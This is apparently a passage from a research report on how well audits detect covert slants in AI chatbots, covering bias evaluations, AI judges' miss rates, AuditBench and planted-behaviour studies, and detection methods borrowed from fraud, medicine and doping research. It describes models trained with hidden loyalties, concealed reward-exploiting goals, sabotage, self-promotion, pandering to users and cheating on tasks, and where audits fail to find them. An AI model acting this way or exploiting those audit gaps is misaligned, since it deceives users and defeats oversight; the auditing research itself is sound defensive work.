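#### The developers' view of their own models

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative in tone. Another model scores each answer from 0 to 1 for faults such as one-sided coverage or opinions the chatbot presents as its own. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored about 30% lower than its predecessors. OpenAI's models were less neutral when answering strongly worded liberal questions than strongly worded conservative ones.

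OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real ChatGPT conversations, which outsiders can't do, and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all responses showed signs of political bias. The Washington Post found that OpenAI's model gave one-sided, left-leaning answers 80% of the time.

The two figures differ partly because OpenAI counted every response, including those about recipes and homework, while the newspaper asked only about contested political issues. If one response in a hundred is about politics, 0.01% of all responses is 1% of the political ones. Different standards probably explain the rest of the gap, since a short answer that gives one side's argument could fail the newspaper's test but pass OpenAI's.

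OpenAI's figure is weak evidence about subtle steering, because the grader evaluates one response at a time and might never flag a slant spread across thousands of individually reasonable answers.

Developers' evaluations can reveal unintended slants, which both companies have an interest in fixing. Like incident reports, these evaluations are less likely to expose a company's own deliberate steering. The questions Anthropic released are more useful for detecting that, because outsiders can run the test themselves.

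#### The smallest slant these audits could detect

The sample-size formula gives a rough idea of how sensitive these designs are. The table shows the smallest shift from 50% that each design could detect with 80% power if each question, or matched pair of questions, has a yes-or-no result and the auditor compares two models or two versions of one model.

| Audit | Size | If every item is independent | If only separate topics or questions count |
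|---|---|---|---|
| Phan and colleagues | 1,000 matched pairs on 50 pairs of subjects | 6 points | 26 points |
| Anthropic | 1,350 matched pairs on 150 topics | 5 points | 16 points |
| OpenAI | About 500 questions on 100 topics | 9 points | 19 points |
| Cen and colleagues | 12,606 prompts based on 573 questions | 2 points | 8 points |

The true figure for each design probably lies between the last two columns. Comparing answers to the same questions would make the test more sensitive, and an unreliable judge would make it less so. The figures for Cen and colleagues show how small a slant their full set of questions could detect. Two of their four published analyses examined how the models described the candidates, such as which one they called most trustworthy, but each used only some of the questions and so was probably less sensitive.

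All these figures apply to a slant that runs across the whole test. A slant on one topic must be larger to be detected, because fewer matched pairs cover it. The audit by Phan and colleagues has 20 matched pairs for each pair of subjects, enough to detect a shift of about 38 points. Anthropic's audit has nine matched pairs per topic, enough to detect only a shift from 50% to nearly 100%. A 30-point slant on one of 50 topics would move the overall average by 0.6 points, which none of these designs could distinguish from chance.

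### Testing the product that people use

Cen and colleagues questioned the models through the interfaces that programmers use rather than through consumer chatbots such as ChatGPT, partly because the chatbots limited the number of questions and retained information from earlier conversations. As a result, they would have missed any slant that a company introduced through its chatbot's system prompt. The New York Times used the same kind of access in its 2025 analysis of Grok to compare versions of the model under different instructions.

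Phan and colleagues measured how much difference a system prompt can make. They tested Claude Opus 4.7 with and without the political even-handedness instructions that Anthropic gives Claude and publishes, which are meant to reduce bias. Adding the instructions raised the model's sentiment consistency from 39.3% to 50.8% but lowered its score for giving helpful answers from 64.3% to 52.4%. An auditor who tested only the underlying model could miss a secret instruction meant to increase bias.

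Even an audit of the chatbot itself can miss a slant that depends on the user. *AI Pandering* (2026) had AI-controlled users with different political views talk to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The users never stated their ideology outright, but the chatbots moved towards the user's initial position in 60–90% of conversations. The chatbots also recommended different news sources to different users and expressed different confidence in the same facts.

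This tailoring is probably unplanned flattery, and so not covert steering. But an operator could tailor answers deliberately, such as by recommending a sponsor's product only to users who seem wealthy. A standard list of questions with no information about the user would not trigger such an instruction. Averages can also hide tailoring, because a chatbot that moves ten points to the left for half its users and ten points to the right for the other half looks neutral overall.

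*AI Pandering* avoids both problems by comparing the answers that different users get on the same subject, which also provides a baseline without an earlier version of the model. This takes more work, because an auditor testing 300 topics with ten kinds of user has 3,000 combinations to check and needs enough answers for each one.

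## How often do auditors find a slant that was planted on purpose?

A power calculation gives the smallest slant that a well-designed audit could find. Real auditors may do worse, because they might ask about the wrong subjects, misread the answers or give up too early. Researchers can measure how well auditors actually do by planting a known number of slants and counting how many the auditors miss.

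The auditor in these tests is usually another AI model. In some tests it judges single answers, and in others it questions the model being tested freely to work out what is wrong.

### Judging single answers

Srivastav and colleagues tested how well AI judges recognise hidden manipulation in single answers. They wrote 4,000 prompts, 400 for each of ten kinds of manipulation, and arranged for half of the answers to be manipulative. They then either told a judge which kind to look for, gave it definitions of all ten, or asked only whether the answer contained any hidden manipulation.

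| Judge | Missed when told the kind | Missed with all ten definitions | Missed when told nothing | Clean answers wrongly flagged when told nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12% | 9% | 20% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18% | 18% | 27% | 10% |
| o3 | 22% | 33% | 52% | 3% |

Auditors of real products usually don't know what kind of steering to expect, so the miss rate without any description is the most relevant. Giving GPT-5.4 all ten definitions reduced its miss rate from 27% to 18% but raised the share of clean answers it wrongly flagged from 10% to 21%.

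Newer models and models that reason at length were not reliably better. GPT-5.4 missed more than the older GPT-4.1, and o3, a reasoning model, missed more than either. Srivastav and colleagues read the reasoning of another judge, Qwen QwQ-32B, and found that it often explained manipulative answers away as harmless.

A low miss rate means little by itself, since a judge that flagged every answer would miss nothing. Claude Opus 4 missed only 2% of the manipulative answers, but it also flagged 66% of the clean ones. Some of those flags may have been justified, because a clean answer could contain a manipulation that nobody had planted. But this can't explain why o3 missed half of the manipulations that researchers had planted.

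The test was also easier than a real audit, because the manipulative answers were all openly manipulative and the judges only had to spot crude steering.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Half of the answers in the test were manipulative. The prevalence in a real product is probably far lower, so a judge's precision would be lower too. The formula is:

precision = (*d* × *π*) ÷ (*d* × *π* + *f* × (1 − *π*))

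Here *d* is the share of manipulative answers that the detector flags, *f* is its false-positive rate and *π* is the prevalence. The top of the fraction counts the correct flags, and the bottom counts all flags.

GPT-5.4 missed 27% of the manipulative answers when told nothing, so its detection rate *d* is 0.73. Its false-positive rate *f* is 0.10. If 1% of answers are manipulative, its precision is 0.0073 ÷ (0.0073 + 0.0990), or about 7%. Out of 10,000 answers, it would correctly flag 73 of the 100 manipulative ones and wrongly flag 990 of the 9,900 clean ones. Someone would have to read all 1,063 flagged answers to find those 73.

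At a prevalence of 10%, about 45% of its flags would be correct, and at 0.1%, fewer than 1% would be. For half of the flags to be correct at a prevalence of 1%, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.7% with no more misses. o3 flags fewer answers, and 14% of its flags would be correct, but it would find only 48 of the 100 manipulative answers.

An auditor can show that a model is slanted without identifying every slanted answer. If GPT-5.4 flags 10% of a clean model's answers, it should flag about 10.6% of the answers from a model that manipulates users 1% of the time. But to detect such a small difference reliably, the auditor would need a clean model for comparison and roughly 37,000 answers from each model.

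### Investigating a whole model

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the more open-ended task of finding what was unusual about a model. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a model that anyone can download. For each behaviour, they trained four copies in different ways, which made 56 models with one planted behaviour each. Asking these models about their behaviour rarely revealed it.

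Several of the behaviours resemble covert steering. One model slightly favoured Russia's interests when it discussed policy, and another promoted itself when it summarised information. Others are less realistic, such as getting defensive about the dignity of inanimate objects.

The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model. It questioned each model until it had written 25,000 tokens (roughly 19,000 words), then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues did 16 runs per model, 896 in total, with each set of tools.

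With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. In that tool, a helper model wrote up to 100 varied pieces of text, and the audited model continued them instead of replying to a user. Such continuations can reveal what a model learned in training, but consumer chatbots don't usually let users generate them.

The 58.0% is an average of very different results. Runs with the tool succeeded about 85% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but the published figures imply a success rate of only about 31% on models that had learned from example conversations.

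Extra evidence sometimes lowered the agent's success rate. One tool altered the model's internal state to make it more honest, but the altered models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%. The agent also did slightly worse, at 30.9%, when it could read the results of Petri, a program in which one AI model invents situations to test another. With those results, the agent asked roughly a third as many questions of its own, and in half of these runs it used its questions to follow up on ideas from Petri.

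Ten guesses per run is a generous allowance. Even in a successful run, most of the guesses would usually be wrong, and a regulator would have to investigate all ten. The agent also had to make ten guesses whatever it found, so it would have made ten about a clean model too. AuditBench therefore gives a miss rate but no useful false-positive rate.

### Are visible behaviours easier to find?

The results generally support the idea that crude slants are easier to find than subtle ones. In a summary of an earlier version of the study, Sheshadri and colleagues say that flattery, emotional bonding and self-promotion appeared in nearly every response, and that the agent identified them very reliably through ordinary chat. It often failed to find behaviours that depended on context, such as the preference for Russia, because its questions never triggered them.

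Four of the planted behaviours show what else matters. The rows with 16 or 32 runs cover only some versions of the model.

| Planted behaviour | When it appears | Found with ordinary chat | Found with another tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholds information that might help users harm animals | When the conversation involves harm to animals | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64, with Petri's results |
| Agrees with users who are wrong | When a user makes a mistake | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64, with Petri's results |
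| Is sceptical of AI regulation | When the conversation turns to specific laws | 1 of 16 runs | 15 of 16, with text continuations |
| Gives Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback | When the user seems to work there | Rarely | 29 of 32, with invented user messages |

The agent found the scepticism about regulation in almost every run with the right tool, so the slant was not especially faint. With ordinary chat, the agent seldom asked the right questions. Another tool, which listed concepts active inside the model, raised the agent's success rate to 8 of 16 runs, because concepts such as AI governance suggested a subject to ask about.

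The first two rows don't fit a simple rule that behaviours which appear more often are easier to find. The agent almost always found the withholding of information about animals, even though it appears only when the subject comes up. Perhaps an auditor looking for unusual values soon asks about animals, and a refusal is easy to notice. Agreeing with mistaken users could happen in almost any conversation, but the agent had to make a mistake first to see it, and could easily take the agreement for politeness.

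An auditor therefore has to raise the right subject and notice that the answer is odd. An auditor looking for the effects of WhatsApp's note against mentioning regulators would find both difficult.

Auditors have done much better with blatant misconduct. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person and an auditing agent together examined models that Anthropic had trained to openly sabotage the company. They identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of two harmless models. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), auditors from three model families read the work logs of AI agents and caught obvious cheating in all five known cases.

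These perfect scores come from very few cases. An auditor that caught only 37% of saboteurs would still catch three out of three about 5% of the time, and one that wrongly flagged half of harmless models would still clear two out of two a quarter of the time. The results also concern sabotage and cheating, not slanted answers.

### Amplifying a narrow preference

In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) planted narrower slants. They gave one copy of a small Llama model a preference for owls and another a preference for Fanta, and chose versions that hardly ever mentioned owls or Fanta in answers about other subjects. When asked about soft drinks, the Fanta model named Fanta in half of its answers. Petri, which was not given the subject, identified the owl preference in 37% of its 30 sessions and the Fanta preference in 33%.

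Talaei and colleagues then amplified the preferences:

1. The auditor obtains the suspect model and the original model from which somebody made it.
2. The auditor attaches a small trainable add-on to the original and leaves the rest of the original unchanged.
3. Training adjusts the add-on until the original imitates the suspect on 5,000 everyday requests that have nothing to do with the planted preference.
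4. The auditor questions the original with its add-on, instead of the suspect.

The training in step 3 compares the probabilities that the two models assign to each possible next word. For each request *x*, it reduces the following quantity, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are identical:

Σ *p*(*y* | *x*) × log [*p*(*y* | *x*) ÷ *q*(*y* | *x*)]

*p* is the suspect's probability for a word *y*, *q* is the probability from the original with the add-on, and the sum covers all possible words.

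The method works because the add-on is too small to copy every difference between the models. The planted preference shifts probabilities in a consistent direction across many requests, while the other effects of training are more scattered. In the owl model, the eight strongest patterns of difference contained 86% of the shift towards owl-related words but only 51% of the total difference. A small add-on mainly learns these patterns and leaves out the scattered changes that had kept the preference from showing elsewhere. When Talaei and colleagues retrained the whole model, it copied those changes too, and Petri found the owl preference in only 17% of sessions.

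| Model and preference | Petri, before amplification | Petri, after amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, owls | 37% | 70% |
| Llama, Fanta | 33% | 100% |
| Qwen, owls | 12% | 40% |
| Qwen, Fanta | 8% | 47% |

The improvement is large for both model families, but Petri still missed the preferences in more than half of the sessions with Qwen. The AuditBench agent's success rate on the Llama models also rose after amplification, from 13% to 30% for owls and from 17% to 67% for Fanta.

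The main practical obstacle is that the auditor needs the original model and the suspect model's word probabilities. A company that pays a contractor to adapt an open model would have both, but outsiders who want to audit a commercial chatbot generally have neither. If the developer itself introduced the slant, it also controls whether auditors can get them.

The planted preferences may also suit the method unusually well. Each consistently favoured one thing, whereas a political slant might involve different choices of words and facts on every subject. Talaei and colleagues say their method still has to be extended to cover political framing.

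### Why repeating the audit is not enough

If one session has a 33% chance of finding a preference, ten independent sessions would have a 98% chance of finding it at least once.

The sessions also produce false findings. In about a quarter of the sessions on both the owl and the Fanta models, the auditor reported a bias in favour of nuclear energy, which nobody had planted. At that rate, there is a 94% chance that at least one of ten sessions would report it. An auditor who ran ten sessions and believed every finding would almost always report the false nuclear bias as well as the real preference.

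Counting how often each finding recurs is more reliable, and Talaei and colleagues measured detection that way. But before amplification, the true preferences came up in 33% and 37% of sessions with Llama, not far above the 25% for the false finding about nuclear energy. With Qwen they came up in only 12% and 8%, so a false finding that common would have drawn more suspicion than either true preference.

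The bias towards nuclear energy might have come from the original model. An auditor could check by running the same sessions on that model, but this again requires access to it.

Repeated sessions may not be independent, since the same auditor with the same instructions is likely to ask similar questions and miss the same subjects. In AuditBench, the agent found the scepticism about AI regulation in one of 16 runs with ordinary chat. Someone who read all 16 reports would have had to pick that correct guess out of 160.

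### What deeper access adds

Developers and outsiders they authorize can examine more than a model's answers. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a 2025 contest in which three of four human teams found an objective that Samuel Marks and colleagues had hidden in a model. In another contest, chat access alone was not enough to identify models that were concealing their abilities.

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an AI agent with tools for examining a model's internals succeeded 42% of the time at an auditing challenge that Anthropic had previously given to human teams. In one example, the agent found signs in the internals that a model recommended bottled water too often, and confirmed this with further tests.

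Access to a model's internals doesn't guarantee better results. In AuditBench, every tool that examined or altered them did worse than the best tools that relied on varied prompts. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted known behaviours in hundreds of copies of a model and trained a single add-on that made the copies describe their own behaviour. They then attached the add-on to the AuditBench models, which had not been used to train it.

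With this add-on, the agent succeeded in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. The advantage may be smaller than this, because Sheshadri and colleagues have since corrected a fault in some of their models, and their best tool now scores 58.0%.

The add-on was better at revealing behaviours than goals. Shenoy and colleagues also tested it on a model with 52 planted behaviours that all served one hidden goal, to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. The model described 16 of the behaviours but never stated the goal.

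Knowing what to look for can matter more than the choice of test. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that fixed chat-style tests detected a hidden loyalty to a politician 0% of the time when auditors didn't know who the politician was, and at most 17% of the time when they did.

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) offer a way to test a specific suspicion about a model. They compared five models with hidden behaviours, such as leaving out obvious risks, with five clean counterparts. Ten prompting techniques produced each behaviour at about the same rate in both models of a pair, so the techniques could not identify the model with the hidden behaviour.

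Kane and colleagues then retrained 5% of each model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, on blatant examples of the behaviour. In all five pairs, the model that already had the behaviour began to show it more strongly than its clean counterpart. The auditor doesn't need to know when the behaviour normally appears, but has to guess roughly what it is to write the examples.

A rough guess can be enough. For the AuditBench model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the examples dismissed a company's internal safety checks and argued for releasing powerful models quickly. However, Kane and colleagues used only AuditBench models that clearly showed their planted behaviour to begin with, and did not compare their method with others in a realistic audit. The method also requires permission to retrain the model. Some developers sell retraining as a service, but not in the restricted form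 the method needs.

### Would the same rates apply to real products?

These detection rates don't transfer directly to commercial chatbots, where the true rates could be higher or lower. Talaei and colleagues used models with three or four billion parameters, and even the 70-billion-parameter model in AuditBench is old by late 2026. A slant might be subtler in newer models, but newer auditors might also ask better questions than Claude Haiku 4.5 did.

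Sheshadri and colleagues planted behaviours through narrow extra training. Slants planted this way may leave clearer traces inside a model than slants that develop more gradually. Most of the deliberate changes in the known public cases were written instructions, not extra training. An auditor might expose such an instruction just by asking the model for it, as a user did with Grok in February 2025. Tests of trained-in slants could therefore underestimate how easy some real cases are to find.

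Auditors in these tests also tend to know that there is something to find. Talaei and colleagues told Petri that the model had a planted preference and asked Petri to identify it. Two of their five sets of instructions listed animals, drinks and brands among the things the preference might involve. An auditor of a real chatbot would have no such list and might reasonably stop after an hour of normal answers.

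*How to train your model organism* (2026) uses a more realistic instruction. It tells the auditor only that a medical model may or may not be biased, so the auditor can conclude that there is no bias. A test that includes clean models can measure how often the auditor wrongly calls them biased, as well as how often it misses a real slant.

Experiments with more recent auditors suggest that small changes in their instructions can greatly affect the results. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, used GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 as auditors to test whether AI coding agents would cheat on impossible tasks. Judges scored the cheating from 1 to 10. When the auditor could read records of how the same agent had behaved in an earlier test, the average score rose in all four combinations of auditor and agent, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. A short description of the earlier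 test, without the records, produced most of the increase.

Giving the auditor a real software project as inspiration had the opposite effect in two combinations, and in one of them the score fell from 4.8 to 1.3. The agents under test were the same throughout, so whether an auditor reported a serious problem or almost none might have depended on its materials. Slater and colleagues planted nothing, so their experiment doesn't measure a miss rate. They also tested whether agents gave in to users who wanted a bad change to the code. The extra material had no consistent effect there, so auditors can't apply one standard correction for it.

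## How do other fields estimate what they have failed to catch?

Researchers who plant a slant in a model know afterwards exactly what the auditors missed. No one has a comparable record for accounting fraud, medical injuries, invented research data or doping in sport. Researchers in those fields estimate the number of undetected cases by comparing the cases found in the usual way with a second source of information. Every such estimate depends on an assumption that is hard to check, but researchers can often work out whether the estimate will be too high or too low if the assumption fails.

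### A sudden rise in scrutiny

In 2001 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited about a fifth of the large companies on US stock markets. It collapsed after a scandal at one of its clients, the energy company Enron. Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to look hard for anything Andersen had missed. Journalists, investors and short sellers (traders who profit when a share price falls) also examined these companies more closely.

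*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses Arthur Andersen's collapse to estimate how much fraud normally stays hidden. It compares 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies, and counts only frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. These frauds began before anyone expected the extra scrutiny that followed the collapse, so it could not have deterred them.

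Suppose that a share *φ* of the companies in each group was committing fraud. Let *d* be the detection probability under normal scrutiny and *s* the detection probability under the extra scrutiny. The share of companies with a discovered fraud is then *φ* × *d* in the normal group and *φ* × *s* among the former Andersen clients. Dividing one by the other gives:

normal discovery rate ÷ discovery rate among former Andersen clients = (*φ* × *d*) ÷ (*φ* × *s*) = *d* ÷ *s*

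The unknown share *φ* cancels out. If the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud, *s* is 1 and the ratio is *d*. For example, if investigators found fraud at 2% of normal companies and 6% of former Andersen clients, normal scrutiny would catch one fraud in three.

Dyck and colleagues did this for four kinds of misconduct:

| Kind of misconduct | Estimated detection probability |
|---|---|
| Securities fraud that auditors exposed | 0.29 |
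| Accounts that companies later corrected, leaving out clerical errors | 0.34 |
| Securities fraud of all kinds | 0.47 |
| Accounting cases that the US markets regulator pursued | 0.52 |

Their best estimate of the share of frauds that are detected is 0.33, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 0.45, which means about two frauds in three go undetected. The estimate combines the first two rows, because new auditors are better placed to find bad accounts than a secret price-fixing deal. In an average year, 3.4% of large companies were committing a securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing by 0.33 suggests that about 10% were committing one, whether or not it was ever detected.

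Apart from sampling error, 0.33 is an upper bound, because the new auditors and everyone else surely missed some frauds. If they found only 80% of them, the real detection probability is 0.33 × 0.8, or about 0.26. If they found half, it is about 0.17. The Enron scandal probably also made people more suspicious of companies that Andersen had never audited, which would have raised the "normal" discovery rate and made detection look better than it usually is.

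It would be a more serious problem if Andersen's clients had committed more fraud than the other companies. Investigators would then have found more of it even without looking harder, and the estimate of 0.33 would be too low. Dyck and colleagues compared the two groups on eight measures of fraud from 1998 to 2000 and found no sign that Andersen's clients were worse. They also found similar rates of discovery in both groups from 2004 to 2006, after the extra scrutiny had ended. If that scrutiny had only sped up discoveries that would have happened anyway, the former Andersen clients should have had a lower rate in those years.

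Like measurements of slant, the study can't establish intent. Companies settled the fraud cases out of court, so the counts are of alleged fraud. Estimates of the detection probability also depend heavily on the method and the definition. Dyck and colleagues mention a statistical model of accounting manipulation, by Anastasia Zakolyukina, that put it at only 0.06.

### Overlapping sources

Biologists who want to know how many fish live in a lake can catch some, mark them, release them and later catch some more. If a third of the second catch carries marks, the first catch was probably about a third of all the fish. This is called capture-recapture, and it also works on lists of cases. The simplest version, the Lincoln-Petersen estimate, is:

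total = *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m*

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of cases that two sources found, and *m* is the number that both found. Suppose a newspaper has found 30 cases of covert steering, a research group has found 20, and 10 are on both lists. The research group found a third of the newspaper's cases. If it also found a third of the cases the newspaper missed, its 20 cases are a third of the total, so the total is 60. The two lists contain 40 different cases, so about 20 are missing from both.

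The method assumes that being on one list makes a case neither more nor less likely to be on the other. That assumption fails when some cases are easier to find than others, even if the two sources never communicate. In the earlier made-up example, there are 20 crude cases (detection probability 0.8) and 80 subtle ones (0.05). If two sources search independently with those chances, each finds 16 crude cases and 4 subtle ones on average, and about 13 cases appear on both lists, nearly all of them crude. The estimate is 20 × 20 ÷ 13, or about 31 cases, when there are 100.

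Estimating the crude and subtle cases separately would fix this in principle. But with these numbers, the two sources would have any subtle cases in common only about one time in five, and with no overlap the formula would divide by zero.

The statistician Anne Chao devised a formula that allows for such differences by giving only a minimum. With many sources, the number of unseen cases is at least about:

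*f*₁² ÷ (2 × *f*₂)

*f*₁ is the number of cases that exactly one source found, and *f*₂ is the number that exactly two found. If 12 cases have one source and 6 have two, the formula gives 144 ÷ 12 = 12, so there are probably at least 12 more cases that no source found. If sources keep finding cases that no other source has, there are probably many left.

To see where the formula comes from, suppose that sources report each case an average of *λ* times, purely by chance. The expected shares of cases with zero, one and two reports are then e^(−*λ*), *λ*e^(−*λ*) and *λ*²e^(−*λ*) ÷ 2. Squaring the second and dividing by twice the third gives e^(−*λ*), the share that nobody reported. If *λ* varies from case to case, the same calculation gives less than the true share, so the result is a lower bound.

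With only a few sources, the formula needs a correction factor of (*t* − 1) ÷ *t*, where *t* is the number of sources. This reduces the estimate of 12 unseen cases to 8 with three sources and 6 with two.

Neither formula can count cases that no source is able to catch. If the example included 1,000 more cases, all too subtle for any journalist, user or auditor to find, they would add nothing to the 12 cases with one source or the 6 with two, so Chao's minimum would still be 12. That minimum would be correct, but a reader could easily mistake it for a rough estimate of all the unseen cases.

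Sources that copy each other make the estimate too low. If a post about a strange chatbot reply goes viral and several journalists write about it, each article looks like a separate discovery, although only the user who posted the reply discovered anything. If a second outlet repeats 6 of the 12 single-source cases, the number of cases with one source falls from 12 to 6, and the number with two rises from 6 to 12. Chao's minimum then drops from 12 to 1.5, so the record looks almost complete even though nobody has found a new case.

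The estimate can also be too high. Journalists may avoid stories that a competitor has already published, and two databases may describe one affair so differently that a researcher counts it as two cases. Both reduce the apparent overlap, and even Chao's formula may then not give a true minimum.

### A deeper second look

Researchers can also take a sample of items that have already been through the usual checks and examine them much more thoroughly. They can then directly estimate the share of problems that the usual checks missed, if the thorough examination finds nearly everything and the sample is typical.

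Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, estimated how many injuries caused by medical care hospitals fail to catch. They reviewed 795 randomly chosen patient records from October 2004 at three large US hospitals with strong safety programmes. Trained reviewers searched the records for "triggers", such as an antidote, an abnormal laboratory result or an order to stop a medicine. When they found a trigger, they looked more closely for an injury, and doctors had to confirm any injury the reviewers found.

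| Method | Injuries found |
|---|---|
| Voluntary reports by hospital staff | 4 |
| Automated search of the codes that hospitals record at discharge | 35 |
| Review of patient records with triggers | 354 |

Injuries occurred in about a third of the hospital stays. The record review found 14 that required a life-saving intervention and 4 that ended in death, but even these serious injuries were all missing from the staff reports.

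At one hospital, a separate team checked all the methods by reading everything available about each patient. The trigger review had found 94.9% of the injured patients, the automated search 5.8% and the voluntary reports none. Another automated search, which used many more codes, found 46.6% but also wrongly flagged about 10% of the uninjured patients.

Even the most thorough review could find only what somebody had written down, so Classen and colleagues regard their total as a minimum. Every method would miss an injury that no nurse or doctor recorded, just as capture-recapture misses a case that no source can catch.

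#### False data in medical trials

*False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020) covers 526 clinical trials submitted to the journal between February 2017 and March 2020. Carlisle, an editor at *Anaesthesia*, found false data in 44% of the 153 trials for which researchers supplied a spreadsheet of every patient's measurements, but in only 2% of the 373 trials without one.

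A spreadsheet contains thousands of numbers, and invented ones tend to form patterns. Carlisle coloured cells by value to reveal duplicates, plotted columns to find repeated sequences, and counted how often each final digit occurred. Articles usually give only averages, which were a poor guide to whether the data were false. Carlisle also tested whether patients' averages at the start of each trial were suspiciously alike or different, but 84% of the trials with false data would have passed at the threshold another leading journal uses.

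The gap between 44% and 2% exaggerates what the spreadsheets added, because the two groups of trials already differed. Until March 2019, Carlisle requested spreadsheets only for trials that looked suspicious. After that, the journal requested them from everyone in the seven countries that submitted the most papers. Comparing all trials before and after this change is fairer. Carlisle found false data in 4% of the earlier trials and 29% of the later ones, although the journal had no particular reason to expect that authors had suddenly become less honest.

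The published figures also imply that roughly 43% of the trials with spreadsheets after the change contained false data, even though the journal was no longer choosing trials mainly because they looked suspicious. This is not an estimate for medical research as a whole, because rates varied greatly between countries and false data can result from incompetence as well as fraud.

The second look missed things too. Carlisle spent hours editing one article before noticing, in its fourth revision, repeated sequences in its spreadsheet. The research team said that a medical student had made up the data. Another trial had already been published in the journal by the time copied blocks of patients were found in its spreadsheet. Carlisle also made the judgements alone and knew which country each trial came from, and admits that this may have affected them.

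Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024), in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, re-examined 209 of the trials from the later period, relying on the journal's original investigations. The journal had judged 35 of them bad enough to retract if they had already been published, and it had patient-level records for all 35. It had no such records for 71 other trials, and judged none of them that bad. It seems unlikely that all 71 were sound, and the people who checked them probably had too little information to tell.

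#### Old records and new tests

Researchers can take a second look years later if the records survive. Dyck and colleagues give the example of companies that secretly backdated share options, so that executives appeared to have received them on a day when the share price was low. Few people understood this was happening until a study in 2005. Because the dates and share prices were still available, other researchers could then check ten years of grants, and they estimated that 12% of listed companies had suspiciously lucky executives or directors. Examining a single grant, however closely, would not have exposed the practice, because one lucky date could have been chance.

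### Anonymous admission

People who have broken a rule usually know it, so researchers can ask them. The difficulty is to make it safe to answer honestly. Ulrich, Pope and colleagues did this for *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (2018), a study of 2,167 athletes at the 2011 World Championships in Athletics and the 2011 Pan-Arab Games. Each athlete received these instructions on a tablet computer:

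1. Think of someone whose date of birth you know.
2. If that person was born between the 1st and the 10th of a month, answer whether the birthday is in the first half of the year.
3. If the person was born later in the month, answer whether you have knowingly broken anti-doping rules in the past 12 months.

The researchers saw only "yes" or "no" and didn't know whom the athlete had in mind. A "yes" might therefore mean nothing more than a birthday in March. But they knew that about 67.1% of people would get the doping question, and that about half of the others would answer "yes". They could therefore work backwards from the total:

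share who doped = (share of "yes" answers − 0.329 × 0.5) ÷ 0.671

The estimate was 43.6% at the World Championships, which corresponds to about 45.7% of athletes answering "yes", and 57.1% at the Pan-Arab Games. Drug tests were positive for 2 of 440 athletes (0.5%) at the World Championships and 24 of 670 (3.6%) at the Pan-Arab Games.

Some athletes answered so fast that they can hardly have read the questions. When Ulrich and colleagues removed the fastest 30% or more, the estimates fell to 30–31% and 45–49%. They concluded that at least 30% and 45% of the athletes had doped, arguing that lying would only make these figures too low because athletes who had doped had more reason to deny it than clean athletes had to confess.

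The survey asked about a whole year, while a test detects only what is still in the body on the day, so dividing 0.5% by 43.6% would not give the detection probability. But the gap is far too wide for this difference in timing alone to explain, which suggests that the tests are unreliable.

#### Two surveys, two answers

The researchers also tried another anonymous method at the same events. Athletes saw four statements about a birthday, each true for about half of people, and one about doping. They reported only how many of the five were true. On average, two of the birthday statements should be true, so an average above two would indicate doping. But the athletes reported averages of 1.80 and 1.95, which implied a negative doping rate.

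*Hidden figures* (Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed these answers, assuming that some athletes had deliberately reported low numbers. Its estimates were 21.2% for the World Championships and 10.6% for the Pan-Arab Games, far below those from the first method.

Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues (2023) replied in *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes* that many athletes had probably just lost count, because they had to keep the total in their heads. A model that allowed for this gave doping estimates of at least 36.7% and 39.9%. Overall, it fitted the answers about as well as the model that assumed deliberate cheating. In a made-up example in which 55% of athletes had doped, the model that assumed deliberate cheating fitted almost perfectly but gave an estimate of 11.2%.

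Athletes have no reason to hide their use of legal food supplements, so a question about supplements helps to decide between the doping estimates. Other research suggests that about 70% of elite athletes take them. The birthday question from the first method gave 70.1%, while the reanalysis by Petróczi and colleagues gave 8.6%. This mismatch is a good reason to distrust the lower doping figures, although the people making the argument were defending their own earlier estimates.

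Broader evidence suggests that doping is less common than it was at those two events. *Doping Prevalence in Sport from Indirect Estimation Models* (Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues, 2026) combined 34 studies with about 46,000 participants. It estimated that 14.1% of competitive athletes in multi-sport surveys had doped in the past year (95% interval: 8.9% to 21.1%). About 1% of drug tests are positive each year. The 2011 events were more competitive than most in the other studies, which may explain part of the difference between 14.1% and 43.6%.

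Anonymity protects people who answer honestly, but it doesn't ensure that participants read the instructions carefully. In the studies that checked, an average of 28.8% of participants had not followed them. Sagoe and colleagues consider this the greatest threat to such surveys, and fewer than half of the studies dealt with it.

### Do the clumsy really get caught more?

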